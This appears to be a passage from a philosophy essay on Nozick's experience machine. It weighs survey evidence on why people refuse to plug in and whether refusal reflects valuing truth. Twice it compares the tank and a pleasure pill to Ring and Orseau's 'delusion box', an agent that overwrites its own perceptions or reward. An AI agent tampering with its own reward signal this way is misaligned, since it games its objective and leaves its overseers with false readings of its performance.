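In *The Experience Machine*, his best-known thought experiment, Robert Nozick (1974) presents a choice between truth and pleasure. He imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like. The user floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain while it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences at a time and, once inside, doesn't know she is in the tank. Nozick expects most people to refuse, for three reasons. They want to do things as well as experience doing them, they want to be a certain sort of person, and they want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

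The novelist in the tank no longer understands her own situation. She thinks she is at her desk, and she would be wrong about what a power failure would do to her body. In this respect she is worse off than Ring and Orseau's agents, which remember the programs they gave to the delusion box.

Her decision to plug in is different, because she makes it while she still knows the truth. She can predict exactly what the machine will do to her, including the false beliefs it will give her, and decide that the pleasure is worth it. In a later version from 1989, Nozick calls the choice "a question of value" and separates it from the question of whether anyone could know they were not already plugged in.

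In surveys, some people who refuse to plug into the experience machine have misunderstood the scenario. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports a study by Dan Weijers (2014) in which 84% of participants chose reality. About a third of those who refused had rejected the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. In a study by Guido Löhr (2018), 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread the scenario in this or a similar way, compared with 39% of other people.

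The surveys also cast doubt on how much people value truth for its own sake. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that people may refuse Nozick's experience machine because they prefer whatever life they already have. He had tested this earlier by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. According to the encyclopedia, only 13% chose reality. But De Brigard described real life differently to different groups of 24 students, and the 13% probably comes from the group told that their real lives were in a maximum-security prison. Weijers provides better evidence. He asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half of her life in a machine, and 55% chose the machine. That was about 40 percentage points more than had accepted Nozick's original offer, but Weijers attributed only 12 of those points to removing the advantage of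 the existing life. The rest came from choosing for someone else and from cutting distractions from the story.

People seem to object less to a change in how they feel than to a change in what they perceive. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill that gives pleasure but leaves perception intact, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill resembles a delusion box that overwrites only the reward, while the machine resembles one that also replaces the camera image. Pills are also more familiar than tanks, which may explain some of the difference.

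Nozick's later version contains the best argument that plugging in does show a failure of understanding. He says that a connection to reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, and that people desire it because it is important. If he is right, the person who plugs in has overlooked a truth about value, even though she is right about everything the machine will do. The best reply is that this truth, unlike the puddle or the open window, affects nothing she could predict, so someone who denies it can't discover the mistake from experience. Someone in constant pain might also agree that contact with reality is valuable and still judge that relief is worth more.

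In Nozick's original version, the novelist comes out of the tank every two years for a few minutes or hours, learns that there is no novel, and chooses again. If she goes back in, she knows what the last two years really were.
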